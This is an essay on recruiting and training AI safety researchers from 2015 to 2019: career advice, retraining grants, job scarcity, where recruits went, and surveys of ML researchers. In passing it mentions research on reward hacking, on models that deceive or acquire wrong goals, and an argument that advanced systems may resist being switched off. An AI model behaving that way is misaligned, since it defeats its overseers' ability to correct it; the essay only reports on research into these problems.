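80,000 Hours relied on an annual survey to find out whether its programs worked. In November 2018 Wiblin asked listeners to report whether the podcast, website or coaching had changed their plans, explaining that donors needed to know. The answers could show that people credited 80,000 Hours with a change. They are weaker evidence of its counterfactual effect, because people whose plans hadn't changed had little reason to reply, and those whose plans had changed can't be sure what they would have done otherwise.

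### What Amodei and Leike looked for

In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that safety researchers needed an extremely strong background in ML and a deep interest in safety. OpenAI did not lower its technical standard for people who wanted to work on safety. Amodei knew of many people with the interest, so the shortage was of people with the skill. He also wanted recruits to have a view of where AI as a whole was going, not just a hope that self-driving cars wouldn't crash.

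Amodei thought a PhD in ML was the natural way into the field, and OpenAI was keen to interview students who had been first author on impressive papers. But Amodei had trained as a physicist and had done no ML until he was about 28, and his co-author Olah had no degree. People without the usual qualifications had to show even more ability than those who had them.

Amodei told listeners to test whether they were suited to the work by choosing a model from a recent paper, programming it themselves and seeing how quickly they could get it to work. He said this was a good guide to how someone would do in graduate school and in OpenAI's test for applicants, and that anyone who found it painful would probably dislike the research too. A 17-year-old could try it at home with about $1,000 of hardware, and Amodei had considered a grant programme to buy the hardware for teenagers who couldn't afford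 it.

Leike preferred a different test when he spoke to Wiblin and Harris the following March. DeepMind employed research engineers who were very good at building models, which gave its research scientists more time to think about ideas. He thought that good researchers tend to become obsessed with puzzles, think about open questions in their spare time, and explain new ideas clearly. Students could find out whether this described them by doing a research project with a supervisor or during an internship. He and Amodei disagreed less than it seems, because Amodei's test is mainly about engineering and Leike's is mainly about research.

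Leike also advised students to get a degree in computer science and mathematics, choose harder courses over easier ones, and publish at least one paper before applying for a PhD. He thought a supervisor with plenty of time was better than a famous one without it. He recommended going to the main ML conferences and reading the papers beforehand, so that students could ask the authors good questions. He said that students needed linear algebra and statistics to do experiments, but didn't need to be mathematical geniuses.

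Leike told people not to hurry into safety research. He thought people who tried to work on it independently early in their careers tended not to succeed. He advised ML students to switch once they had the necessary skills, perhaps late in their PhD or after it. He also thought people worried too much that ordinary ML research would meanwhile help to make AI more powerful. One argument in his favour is that an extra person makes little difference to a large field like ML and much more to a tiny one like safety. But someone who spends five years on ordinary ML may come to enjoy it and never switch.

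PhD places were also hard to get. Leike said that many senior researchers had left universities for companies, so fewer professors remained to train students just as more people wanted to enter the field. A PhD typically took five or six years in the US, or three or four in Europe after a master's degree.

### A guide for engineers

80,000 Hours promoted a quicker route in November 2018. In *PhD or programming?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI and Catherine Olsson, who was then at Google Brain and later worked at Open Philanthropy. Both had left PhD programs and become engineers.

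Olsson wrote a guide to accompany the interview. Olsson (2018), in *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, explained that safety teams needed people to program experiments as well as people to think of them. Applicants should have a degree in a technical subject or comparable experience, and be good enough at programming to pass an interview at Google. They also needed an interest in AI safety and, usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Some jobs required nothing more, and readers who met these conditions could apply straight away. For jobs that involved ML, she suggested roughly these steps:

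1. Find out what the work is like. Olsson recommended two blog posts on why ML programs are hard to get right, one of them by Matthew Rahtz, a former intern at CHAI.
2. Learn the basics by spending a few hours a week on an online course. Programmers could also ask their managers for time to try ML on one of their employer's products.
3. Write to the team you hope to join, describe your plan of study and ask for comments.
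4. Choose one area the team works on, such as deep reinforcement learning or interpretability. Read a few dozen of its main papers and reproduce a few of the algorithms on which they depend.
5. Apply, and name research areas that the employer actually works on.

Reproducing an algorithm means writing a program from the description in a paper and checking that it performs about as well as the original. Olsson expected people to need at least 200 hours of concentrated work to learn this. They didn't have to come up with new ideas or study safety at this stage, and she thought well-known algorithms were probably better practice.

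Olsson warned against trying to read everything. She told Wiblin and Harris that the people she saw fail were most often those who wanted to "get good at ML" in general and read a great deal without preparing for a particular job. Long reading lists also intimidated people. Those who showed their plans to someone already in such a job might learn that half of what they planned was unnecessary. 80,000 Hours had published its own reading list two years earlier. Olsson agreed that wide reading was useful background but said it was no substitute for practice.

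Her guide listed these openings:

| Employer | Work | ML experience required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety team | Software for training AI with human feedback, and data collection for language models | No |
| MIRI | Software engineering | No |
| Ought, which tested whether people could answer hard questions by dividing them into small ones | Research engineering, preferably by people who liked functional programming | No |
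| OpenAI's safety team | Alignment and interpretability | Yes |
| DeepMind | Safety of advanced AI, and the robustness and verification of neural networks | Yes |
| Google AI | Robustness, security, interpretability and learning from human feedback, though it had no safety team as such | Yes |
| CHAI | Tests of alignment ideas, as a visiting scholar for one or two years | Yes |

### Ziegler's six weeks

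Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT, where he helped prove that a file system would never lose its users' data. Stanford accepted him for a PhD in ML although he had almost no experience in the field. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no research idea of his own that he thought would make much difference to AI safety. A medical scare, later found to be a false alarm, added to the pressure.

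He took a couple of months off, helped with a research project at CHAI and decided he would rather build things. He asked Amodei what to study. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning, compiled by Josh Achiam of OpenAI's safety team, and told him to read them and reproduce some of the results.

Ziegler and a housemate did this full-time for about six weeks. They covered 20 to 30 of the papers, usually reading each one for an hour and a half and discussing it for half an hour. They also programmed a handful of the algorithms, which took two to ten days each. They tested each program on very easy tasks before harder ones such as Atari games.

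They learned how much a paper can leave out when they implemented an algorithm called PPO. Their version scored far below the one OpenAI had published. They spent a week on a single bug, which they traced to the unexpected behaviour of a function in TensorFlow, Google's software for ML. They also found small differences between their program and OpenAI's in how each prepared the images from the games, and these affected the score more than some of the real bugs did. Ziegler could hardly have learned this by reading alone, and OpenAI's interviewers wanted to see that he could make such programs work.

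OpenAI and MIRI both offered Ziegler jobs. He chose OpenAI because he found its approach to safety the most promising, and in May 2018 he became the safety team's first research engineer. He took over some of the programming from Christiano and another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, which gave them more time to think about their ideas. Ziegler believed that if OpenAI hadn't hired him, the team would have had one fewer engineer for at least six months. If he was right, a few weeks of study had helped safety research before he would have finished the first year of his PhD.

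But Ziegler was an unusually strong candidate. He could afford to take the time off, he had a housemate to study with, and he got his reading list from the head of the team he wanted to join. Stanford had already accepted him for a PhD, so he would probably have passed 80,000 Hours' older test as well. Six ordinary working weeks are about 240 hours, slightly above Olsson's minimum, but Ziegler worked 12 hours a day for some of his six weeks. Even so, he thought his knowledge was shaky at the end and expected most people to need longer.

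Wiblin pointed out in the interview that one can't judge a strategy only by the people for whom it worked. Ziegler didn't think many others had tried it, but he knew of a couple of good software engineers who had done trials with OpenAI's safety team and found ML too frustrating. One of them went on to work at MIRI. Olsson was more optimistic. She guessed that most software developers could make a similar move, but thought many of them lacked the time and money to retrain.

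### Paying people to retrain

Funders can pay for retraining fairly easily. In her guide, Olsson suggested that readers who needed to leave their jobs could apply to Effective Altruism Grants, which paid for career changes but was not taking applications at the time.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for its retraining programme, through which MIRI made two grants in 2018. One recipient, Carroll Wainwright, later joined the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit through which companies, academics and campaign groups work on the responsible use of AI. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes donations from people in effective altruism, made similar grants to individuals.

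Retraining is cheap compared with a doctorate. Six weeks like Ziegler's would cost a funder less than $5,000 at the rate of Open Philanthropy's PhD fellowship, which pays a stipend of $40,000 a year. An experienced engineer might need more money and several months, but the total would still be much less than five years of stipends and tuition. A funder also learns fairly soon whether the grant has worked, because the recipient has to convince an employer to hire them. An FLI grantee, by contrast, could spend three years on research they might have done anyway.

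The counterfactual effect of the grants is still uncertain, because some engineers have savings and would retrain without one, and the most capable applicants are probably the most likely to do so. MIRI's two grants are also too few to judge the programme by, though one recipient found relevant work.

### Too few jobs

Retraining grants could help people prepare for jobs, but they could not increase the number of jobs available. Olsson's list, which was for readers anywhere in the world, contained seven kinds of job at six employers. OpenAI's safety team had grown from two people in July 2017 to about six by the time of the interview. Its second research engineer had started two weeks earlier, and a third was due to start the following week. The team was growing quickly, but it could hire only a few of the people who might follow Ziegler's example.

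Laboratories nevertheless complained that they couldn't find enough people. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that technical AI safety was so much shorter of talent than of money that he wouldn't worry about donating more. He meant that DeepMind needed people with an ML PhD or equivalent experience who were also excited about safety. Someone who fell slightly short of this might get no offer, however many places were open. Ziegler said that OpenAI might raise its standard further if it hired quickly enough.

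Teams also had trouble absorbing newcomers. Olsson said her group at Google could have done much more, but the experienced members were already spending as much time as they wanted on training others. OpenAI also needed people who could manage projects. MIRI had the same difficulty, which is partly why it hired fewer engineers than it had hoped.

Rejection was common, even for able people. MIRI turned down most applicants to its summer programme, and Open Philanthropy turned down most applicants to its PhD fellowship. Some people never applied, and Wiblin said he often met software developers who were too scared to change careers. He asked his guests for some sign that would reassure these developers. Ziegler, one of the guests, couldn't offer much, since he had doubted himself until the job offers arrived.

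Olsson told people not to blame themselves, because much depended on luck. She had left her PhD in 2016, just when OpenAI was hiring engineers, and she already knew its chief technology officer, Brockman, from MIT.

In Olsson's guide, 80,000 Hours suggested that people who couldn't get a safety job should look for one that would give them relevant experience, and move to safety later. They could apply for one-year residencies at companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. They could also apply for other research engineering jobs at the main AI laboratories, though these were likely to be even more competitive than the safety jobs. Amodei and Leike assured listeners that people with ML skills would have no trouble finding well-paid work. Amodei mentioned a colleague who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla.

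This answers the worry about money, but it is less comforting to someone who retrained to prevent a catastrophe and ends up improving a company's products. Olsson also suggested looking beyond teams with "safety" in their name. She thought that anyone who could get a job at Google Brain or DeepMind could probably find suitable mentors there and work towards relevant research. She worked on inputs that trick ML systems, in a group that did not call itself a safety team. Her suggestion opens up many more jobs but makes it harder to count how many people the advice brought into AI safety.

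### How the advice changed

In a note added to Olsson's guide in February 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote that the need for software engineers in AI safety seemed even greater than in 2018, and that readers didn't need to know as much about AI safety as the guide had implied.

In a later career review, 80,000 Hours still described a doctorate in ML at a good university as the usual first step, and suggested that readers ask whether they could get into one of the top five graduate schools. It added that a PhD wasn't essential, although research jobs at universities and DeepMind would probably require one. Its standard advice now also included Ziegler's route, and it told engineers at highly competitive technology companies that they might be able to retrain for research or move straight into an engineering job.

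More recently, 80,000 Hours has put more emphasis on getting started quickly. It encourages people to apply widely, including to the growing number of fellowships for newcomers, and one of its advisers has written about how to get into AI safety in three months. It also recommends a portfolio project, a real piece of work to show employers. The algorithms Ziegler reproduced served much the same purpose.

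The organisation has become more cautious about the laboratories. In 2017 Wiblin ended his interview with Amodei by offering coaching to people who wanted jobs at places like OpenAI, and he did not warn that such jobs might cause harm. The page with Olsson's guide now carries a notice that working at a leading AI laboratory might do so, with a link to a discussion of whether it could still be worthwhile. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was still weighing the pros and cons of such jobs in May 2026, when he discussed his newly rewritten career guide on The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026). He also discussed the dangerous concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems, problems that call for many skills besides ML.

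## Where the recruits ended up

Recruiters usually reported how many people had applied, attended or started a job. Most of those figures date from 2018 or 2019, when many of the recruits were still students. They don't show which recruits had stayed in AI safety, left it or never quite entered it by late 2026, at least seven years later.

The table is based on a search for every member of five groups from the earlier programmes, chosen in advance. This is fairer than relying on famous cases, which make the outcomes look better than they were, because someone who founds a safety organisation is much easier to find than someone who goes back to ordinary software work.

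| Group | People | Safety research in a company, nonprofit or government | Academic safety research | Other academic ML | Capabilities research | Other or not traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Named members of the DeepMind and OpenAI safety teams, 2018 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CHAI's doctoral students, 2016–2019 | 16 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
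| Open Philanthropy's fellows, 2018 and 2019 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Named MIRI hires, interns and retraining grantees, 2018–2019 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The table groups people by their own work where a source describes it, and otherwise by their employer's main purpose. People who run a safety organisation count as safety researchers even if they now mainly manage. "Not traced" doesn't mean someone has left the field. Adding up the rows would count three people twice, because Amodei and Christiano are in the first two groups and Smitha Milli is in the third and fourth.

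CHAI publishes a list of its former students and their later jobs, but nothing as convenient exists for the other groups. For some people the best source is Rice's *AI Watch*, a website that tracks people and organisations connected with AI safety. It was last updated in June 2024, so a few entries in the table may be more than two years out of date.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

The largest single move was out of OpenAI. According to Timelines Wiki, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left in late 2020 or early 2021 and started Anthropic. Christiano left around the same time to found a nonprofit. In July 2017, Dario Amodei and Christiano had been OpenAI's entire technical safety team.

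Rice's site lists nine people who have worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Olah is a tenth, but the site treats him as two people because it lists him as "Christopher" at OpenAI and "Chris" at Anthropic. The ten came to OpenAI by different routes. Tom Brown had worked on the paper about learning from human preferences, Sam McCandlish was in the first class of OpenAI Fellows, and Benjamin Mann had also been at MIRI. They did not all leave OpenAI at the same time. Catherine Olsson, who wrote the guide for engineers, left well before the split and worked at Google Brain and Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic.

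Moving from OpenAI to Anthropic did not immediately increase the total number of safety researchers. Olah had led OpenAI's interpretability research, and most of it stopped after he left, even though several members of his team stayed. Any gain had to come later, from the people Anthropic hired and the research it funded.

Anthropic also builds and sells some of the most capable AI models, the Claude series, so it is hard to tell which of its staff work on safety. Some employees do both capabilities research, such as training a new Claude model, and safety research, such as looking inside the model for signs of deception. Rice's list of 170 Anthropic employees doesn't separate safety from capabilities staff, and it also includes lawyers and recruiters.

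### The departures of 2024

A second group of safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned, told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for everyone but suspected others shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and unprepared for the consequences. He described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so this account comes only from a former employee who left unhappy.

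Kokotajlo's concerns predated November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and soon had to take him back. Three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats in the process. Open Philanthropy had justified its $30 million grant in 2017 mainly by the influence a seat on this board would bring. The episode showed that this influence could disappear within a few days, whatever it had achieved by then.

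Jan Leike is the best-known of the early recruits who left OpenAI in 2024. He had moved there from DeepMind in 2021 and helped lead its work on aligning superintelligent AI. He resigned in May 2024, said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic later that month. John Schulman also left OpenAI for Anthropic that August.

As experienced people left OpenAI, new people joined. Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins both finished their doctorates at Berkeley in 2024 and now work at OpenAI, Toyer on the model safety team. Safety research at the company therefore continued after the departures.

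### Government institutes

In 2015 no government had an institute for testing advanced AI. Both the United States and Britain now have one, and each has employed an early member of OpenAI's safety team in a senior post. Geoffrey Irving, whose experiments Ziegler had helped program, became chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. Christiano went to the US AI Safety Institute and stayed when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He has worked there on evaluating the most advanced models, including for abilities that matter to national security.

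In September 2026 Christiano also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's business. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he will sit on its safety and security committee, which has authority over the company's safety practices. He will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said he took seriously the possibility of catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

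Christiano's role resembles the one Karnofsky took on in 2017, when he joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety and governance. But Christiano has spent his career on technical safety problems. The committee he joins also operates under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025.

The appointment limits what Christiano can do for the government. He remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI, but according to the OpenAI Foundation he will stand aside from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which had been a large part of his work at CAISI. The table counts him once, as a safety researcher outside the universities, which is accurate wherever he spends most of his time. Separating companies from government in the table would require choosing one of them for him.

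### The six authors and the laboratory teams

Among the other researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, only Jacob Steinhardt stayed in a university. He is an associate professor at Berkeley and is affiliated with CHAI. The research aims he gives on CHAI's website would have fitted easily into the 2016 paper. He wants to make models cope with conditions unlike those in training, prevent reward hacking, and work out how people can oversee systems too large and too widely used for any one person to reason about in detail.

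Schulman stayed only briefly at Anthropic before moving in 2025 to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that develops AI models, so the table lists him under capabilities research. Dan Mané is the only author who was not traced.

Amodei is the most debatable entry in the table. He runs a company that employs many safety researchers and competes to build the most powerful models. One could call him a safety researcher because he founded the company to work on safety, a capabilities researcher because of what it sells, or neither because a chief executive does little research. The table lists him under safety, as it does people who lead safety nonprofits. With groups this small, one such judgement can noticeably change the result. Moving him to capabilities would leave three of the six authors in safety, two in capabilities and one unknown.

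The six authors also weren't recruits in the usual sense, since they were trying to recruit others. Their later careers show that people who were committed early mostly stayed committed, but can't show whether the paper brought in anyone else.

The laboratory teams are harder to trace because neither OpenAI nor DeepMind seems to have published a list of members for 2018. OpenAI's team had about six people that November, and the size of DeepMind's team at the time is unclear. Interviews and press reports name five people at OpenAI (Amodei, Christiano, Irving, Achiam and Ziegler) and three at DeepMind (Krakovna, Leike and Ortega, whom Business Insider had named).

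Six of the eight appear to have stayed in safety research. Krakovna's latest employer in Rice's list is still Google DeepMind. Ziegler went on to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Achiam and Ortega are in the last column. Six out of eight is a high rate, but journalists and interviewers are likely to name the most senior or most committed people. An engineer who spent a year on one of the teams before moving to another part of the company would not be among the eight.

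Most of the early team members already cared about AI risk, so they would probably have worked on it anyway. The work they did with the laboratories' resources is a better measure of the teams' value than the number who stayed.

### Berkeley's doctoral students

The fullest count is for CHAI, the Berkeley centre, whose list yields 16 people. Thirteen are the former students with known dates in the earlier table. The others are Daniel Filan, who was there in these years although his entry gives no dates, and Rachel Freedman and Arnaud Fickinger, who began in autumn 2019. The count leaves out Lawrence Chan, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, because CHAI does not say when he started his PhD.

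| Heading | Students and their latest listed posts |
|---|---|
| Safety research in a company, nonprofit or government | Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta), Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Daniel Filan (MATS) |
| Academic safety research | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton) |
| Other academic ML | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |
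| Capabilities research | Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind) |
| Other or not traced | Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Rachel Freedman and Arnaud Fickinger (listed as students) |

Nine of the 16 are therefore in safety research, at universities or elsewhere. Several of these decisions could have been different.

Milli studies how systems such as Twitter's ranking algorithm affect their users, and how to give them objectives that are better for society. This is safety research if the term covers every kind of serious unintended harm, but it is far from catastrophic risk. Gates is head of community at FAR AI and may do little research there. Sadigh wants robots to interact safely with people, and Russell counted most of her papers as relevant to the centre's goals, but her subject is also a normal branch of robotics. Dennis develops methods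 that automatically build training environments for agents. CHAI describes the aim as better assurance that the agents will perform well and behave stably. The methods also help agents learn faster and more generally, so the table lists them as capabilities research.

A strict count that excludes Milli and Gates gives seven out of 16, and a generous one that adds Sadigh, Dennis, Freedman and Fickinger gives 13. Even seven is high for a group of ML doctoral students, most of whom could have had well-paid jobs in ordinary product development.

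The remaining cases are uncertain because CHAI's information is incomplete and may be out of date. CHAI lists Watkins's employer but not her team. It still lists Kurutach at Cruise, though General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business at the end of 2024. It also lists Freedman and Fickinger as current students seven years after they started. Of the 13, only Hadfield-Menell and perhaps Dennis took that long to finish, so Freedman and Fickinger may have left. The biographies are often older than the job titles above them. Hadfield-Menell's, for instance, still describes his July 2021 start at MIT as upcoming.

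At least four of the nine safety researchers (Filan, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Shah) were interested in the subject before they joined the centre, but the centre may still have mattered a good deal to them. Without somewhere to transfer to, Shah might have finished his doctorate on program synthesis and taken a job in programming languages. CHAI (2020) announced that he had accepted a research scientist post at DeepMind. He now leads its AGI safety and alignment team, according to his profile on FAR AI's website (*Rohin Shah*).

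The same announcement covered Fisac's appointment at Princeton and Hadfield-Menell's at MIT. Academic jobs like these may matter more than their number suggests, because the field had so few professors who could supervise a thesis on safety. The new professors have begun to train researchers. Julian Yocum worked with Hadfield-Menell at MIT before starting a PhD at the Berkeley centre in 2024. Erdem Biyik wrote his thesis under Sadigh at Stanford, spent a year at the centre and then became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California. Recruits can take years to become professors, however. Sadigh was at Stanford by 2018, but Fisac did not start at Princeton until summer 2020, and Hadfield-Menell was due to start at MIT in July 2021, almost five years after the grant that launched the centre.

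### The organisations they founded

Several of the people recruited between 2015 and 2019 responded to the shortage of jobs by creating more employers.

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 to study how to align advanced AI with human interests. Its evaluations group later became METR, headed by Beth Barnes. Barnes was in the Berkeley centre's first group of interns in 2017, when she worked on the mathematics of inferring goals from behaviour. She then worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before joining Christiano. Gleave started FAR AI, which does research and runs events and training programmes for the field, and Hendrycks became director of the Center for AI Safety. Andrew Critch, who had moved from MIRI to Berkeley, helped set up a charity that supports university researchers and now spends most of his time running a company, Encultured AI.

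Filan became a research manager at MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. One of its mentors is Owain Evans, who won FLI grants in 2015 and 2018 and now leads his own research group in Berkeley. Earlier recruits were thus recruiting newcomers, mostly through nonprofits that hadn't existed when they themselves were students.

These organisations were still small in mid-2024. Rice lists 25 people at the Alignment Research Center, 25 at Redwood Research and 32 at the Center for AI Safety, including board members and people who had left, compared with 363 at OpenAI. But Redwood alone was larger than all the best-known technical safety groups of 2016 combined.

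The programme a founder first passed through is not necessarily the reason they later started an organisation. Barnes spent only a few months as an intern at Berkeley, and she had already helped to start a student society at Cambridge concerned with the long-run future. The internship could have confirmed her plans or introduced her to useful people, but it is unlikely to be the reason that METR exists.

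### The fellows of 2018 and 2019

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published an account of where its AI fellows went, so almost nothing useful can be said yet about them as a group. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) still describe the fellows as they were when they won the award, with Michael Janner about to receive his bachelor's degree.

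Milli is the only fellow whose current position appears on the Berkeley centre's list. Two others are easy to find because they became well known for building more capable AI. Aidan Gomez, who wanted to scale neural networks to trillions of parameters, co-founded Cohere, a company that sells language models. Noam Brown, who created the poker program Libratus, joined OpenAI and worked on models that reason at length before answering.

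Three people are too few to judge fifteen by, and the sample is biased. Founders of AI companies attract more attention than professors of statistics, so counting the famous fellows would make the fellowship look like a training scheme for capabilities researchers. Both men were also already doing much the same research when they applied. Their careers suggest that the fellowship failed to redirect them, which is a weaker criticism than saying it helped make them capabilities researchers.

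That leaves twelve fellows, including most of those who worked on reliability. If several now run university groups that study why AI systems fail, the fellowship would look fairly successful by its own loose standard. If most have continued with ordinary ML, it mainly gave money to students who would have done well without it. Checking their publications would settle much of this, and would not take long for only fifteen people.

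### MIRI's recruits

MIRI's recruits are hard to trace for a different reason. Many were programmers working on research that MIRI kept private, whereas academics have web pages and publish under their own names. MIRI's review of 2018 names three new research staff: Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett. Evan Hubinger, Jeremy Schlatter and Seraphina Nix joined later. The review also mentions the interns Alex Appel, Alex Mennen and Alex Zhu, and Carroll Wainwright, one of the two people who received retraining grants. These ten are only some of the people MIRI hired or paid.

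Hubinger moved to Anthropic, where he leads a team that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. That work is related to a paper he co-authored about systems that acquire the wrong goal in training. Weinstein-Raun and Nix went to Redwood Research. The last column of the table shows where the other seven went.

Wainwright's case shows that people can be hard to classify even when their later employers are known. He received one of the retraining programme's two grants in 2018, which totalled about $54,000, an average of $27,000 each. He then went to the Partnership on AI, and Rice later lists him at OpenAI. If he worked on safety there, that would be an excellent return on a small grant, but Rice's list gives only his employer.

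Rice's site lists no organisation after MIRI for Payor, Kmett, Appel and Mennen. It covers only organisations connected with AI safety, so a programmer who returns to an ordinary software company has no further entry, and neither does someone who stays at MIRI for a decade. About two-thirds of the site's roughly 9,000 positions have no end date, so readers often can't tell the two cases apart. Any count that relies on such lists will tend to miss people who left.

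MIRI also ended the research programmes it had hired many of these people for, so some of them had to find other work whether or not they still cared about AI risk. Several people from MIRI joined Redwood, including Weinstein-Raun, Nix and Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris had decided whom to admit to the workshops in Bodega Bay. At Redwood the three worked on experiments with ML systems, a kind of research that MIRI's Haskell programmers had not needed to prepare for.

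## Converting established researchers or training people already concerned

People came to AI safety in two ways. Shlegeris and Weinstein-Raun were programmers who worried about AI risk before they ran ML experiments at Redwood. Hadfield-Menell was already doing a PhD in AI when his supervisor got him interested in the risk. Recruiters with limited money and staff had to decide whether to teach ML to more people like Shlegeris or get more people like Hadfield-Menell interested in AI risk.

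### The two arguments

Parts of both arguments appear in what Karnofsky, Amodei, Leike and 80,000 Hours said, though none of them set out either one in full. The argument for conversion runs like this:

1. Safety research on learning systems needs people who can do original ML research, and training them takes years.
2. Someone who already has the skill can come to care about catastrophic risk much faster than that.
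3. Researchers pay attention to people they respect, so a well-regarded convert brings in students and colleagues.
4. Recruiters should therefore concentrate on persuading established or rising ML researchers.

The argument for retraining starts from a different shortage:

1. Useful safety research depends on choosing problems that bear on catastrophic risk, and few people have the concern and the judgement to choose well.
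2. A capable person who has both can learn enough ML in months.
3. Researchers who come for the money, or because one problem interests them, drift back to whatever their field rewards.
4. Recruiters should therefore teach ML to people who are already worried.

Whether ML skill or concern about safety is scarcer depends on the group. Amodei knew many people who cared about safety and few who were good enough at ML to join his team, but he was hiring for a laboratory that effective altruists admired. At the 2019 ICLR workshop, everyone could do ML research, but Krakovna counted only five papers on long-term safety out of 35.

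"Skill" also covers both engineering and research. Ziegler learned enough engineering in six weeks to get a job at OpenAI, but he had left his PhD partly because he had no research idea he thought would matter much. Berkeley's doctoral students took about five and a half years to become independent researchers. The claim that people can learn ML in months is therefore plausible for some engineers but much less so for research scientists. Even for engineers, it assumes unusual ability. MIRI meant its retraining grants for a few people with very strong technical skills, and expected to pay for three to six months of their time.

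It is harder to say whether converts drift back, because there are few clear converts. Hadfield-Menell changed direction around 2015 and still works on safety at MIT. Aidan Gomez and Noam Brown did much the same research before and after their fellowships, so neither was a convert. People who took up safety early can also leave, as Schulman did.

### What ML researchers thought in 2016

Recruiters can convert established researchers only if they can answer those researchers' reasons for working on something else. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked about some of these reasons in a survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and 352 replied. Respondents read an excerpt from Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous and then judged the problem he described.

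About 70% thought the problem was at least moderately important, including 5% who put it among the most important in the field. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems, and about 8% thought it was more valuable. The most common answer about difficulty was that the problem was about as hard as others, so difficulty doesn't explain why most thought working on it now was less valuable. In answer to a separate question, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less.

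Many of these researchers evidently accepted that the problem was real but saw no reason to work on it yet. Their forecasts seem hard to reconcile with this. Taken together, they implied a 10% chance that within nine years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Karnofsky had based his case for funding on a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The median respondent also gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

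However, the forecasts depended heavily on the question's wording. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a logically similar question, about the automation of all occupations, the forecast for a 10% chance moved from nine years away to 20, and for a 50% chance from 45 years to 122. A researcher whose estimate depends so much on wording may not be using it to choose research topics.

The 21% response rate is another reason for caution. The invitation didn't mention the subject, which should have reduced the number of people who replied because they had strong views. But respondents had fewer citations on average than a sample of people who didn't reply (about 2,700 versus 4,500) and had spent less time in the field. The survey is therefore weaker evidence about the eminent researchers who matter most to a conversion strategy. FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy supported the survey,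 so the recruiters could have known by 2017 that doubts about timing were a bigger obstacle than disbelief.

### Persuading researchers one at a time

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a former doctoral student at the Berkeley centre, interviewed 97 researchers individually for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates presented two arguments to them, first that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and second that such systems will have an incentive to stop people switching them off. The researchers were divided on both. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but fewer than half had heard of AI alignment.

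The interviews seem to have changed beliefs more often than behaviour. Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that 82 of the 86 people contacted five or six months later replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. None of that 15% had expressed an interest in alignment research during the interview.

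Thirteen of the 55 people who answered a question about working on alignment were potentially interested. Almost all first wanted to learn more, find a more specific research question or have some incentive to do the work. The share is probably lower among ML researchers in general, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. The follow-up has a similar weakness, since people were telling a friendly interviewer whether the interview had been worthwhile. Gates also had no comparison group of researchers who hadn't been interviewed.

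Gates tried to predict whom a conversation would affect, and mostly failed. Neither researchers' initial sympathy for the arguments nor their guess at when AGI would arrive predicted a lasting effect. But people who thought AGI would never come were seldom concerned about AI risk. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were somewhat more sympathetic, with a rank correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people. If this held up, the researchers with the most standing would be among the easier ones to persuade. But Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some will have appeared by chance.

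Gates also helped run a small study, described in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* About 28 randomly chosen authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

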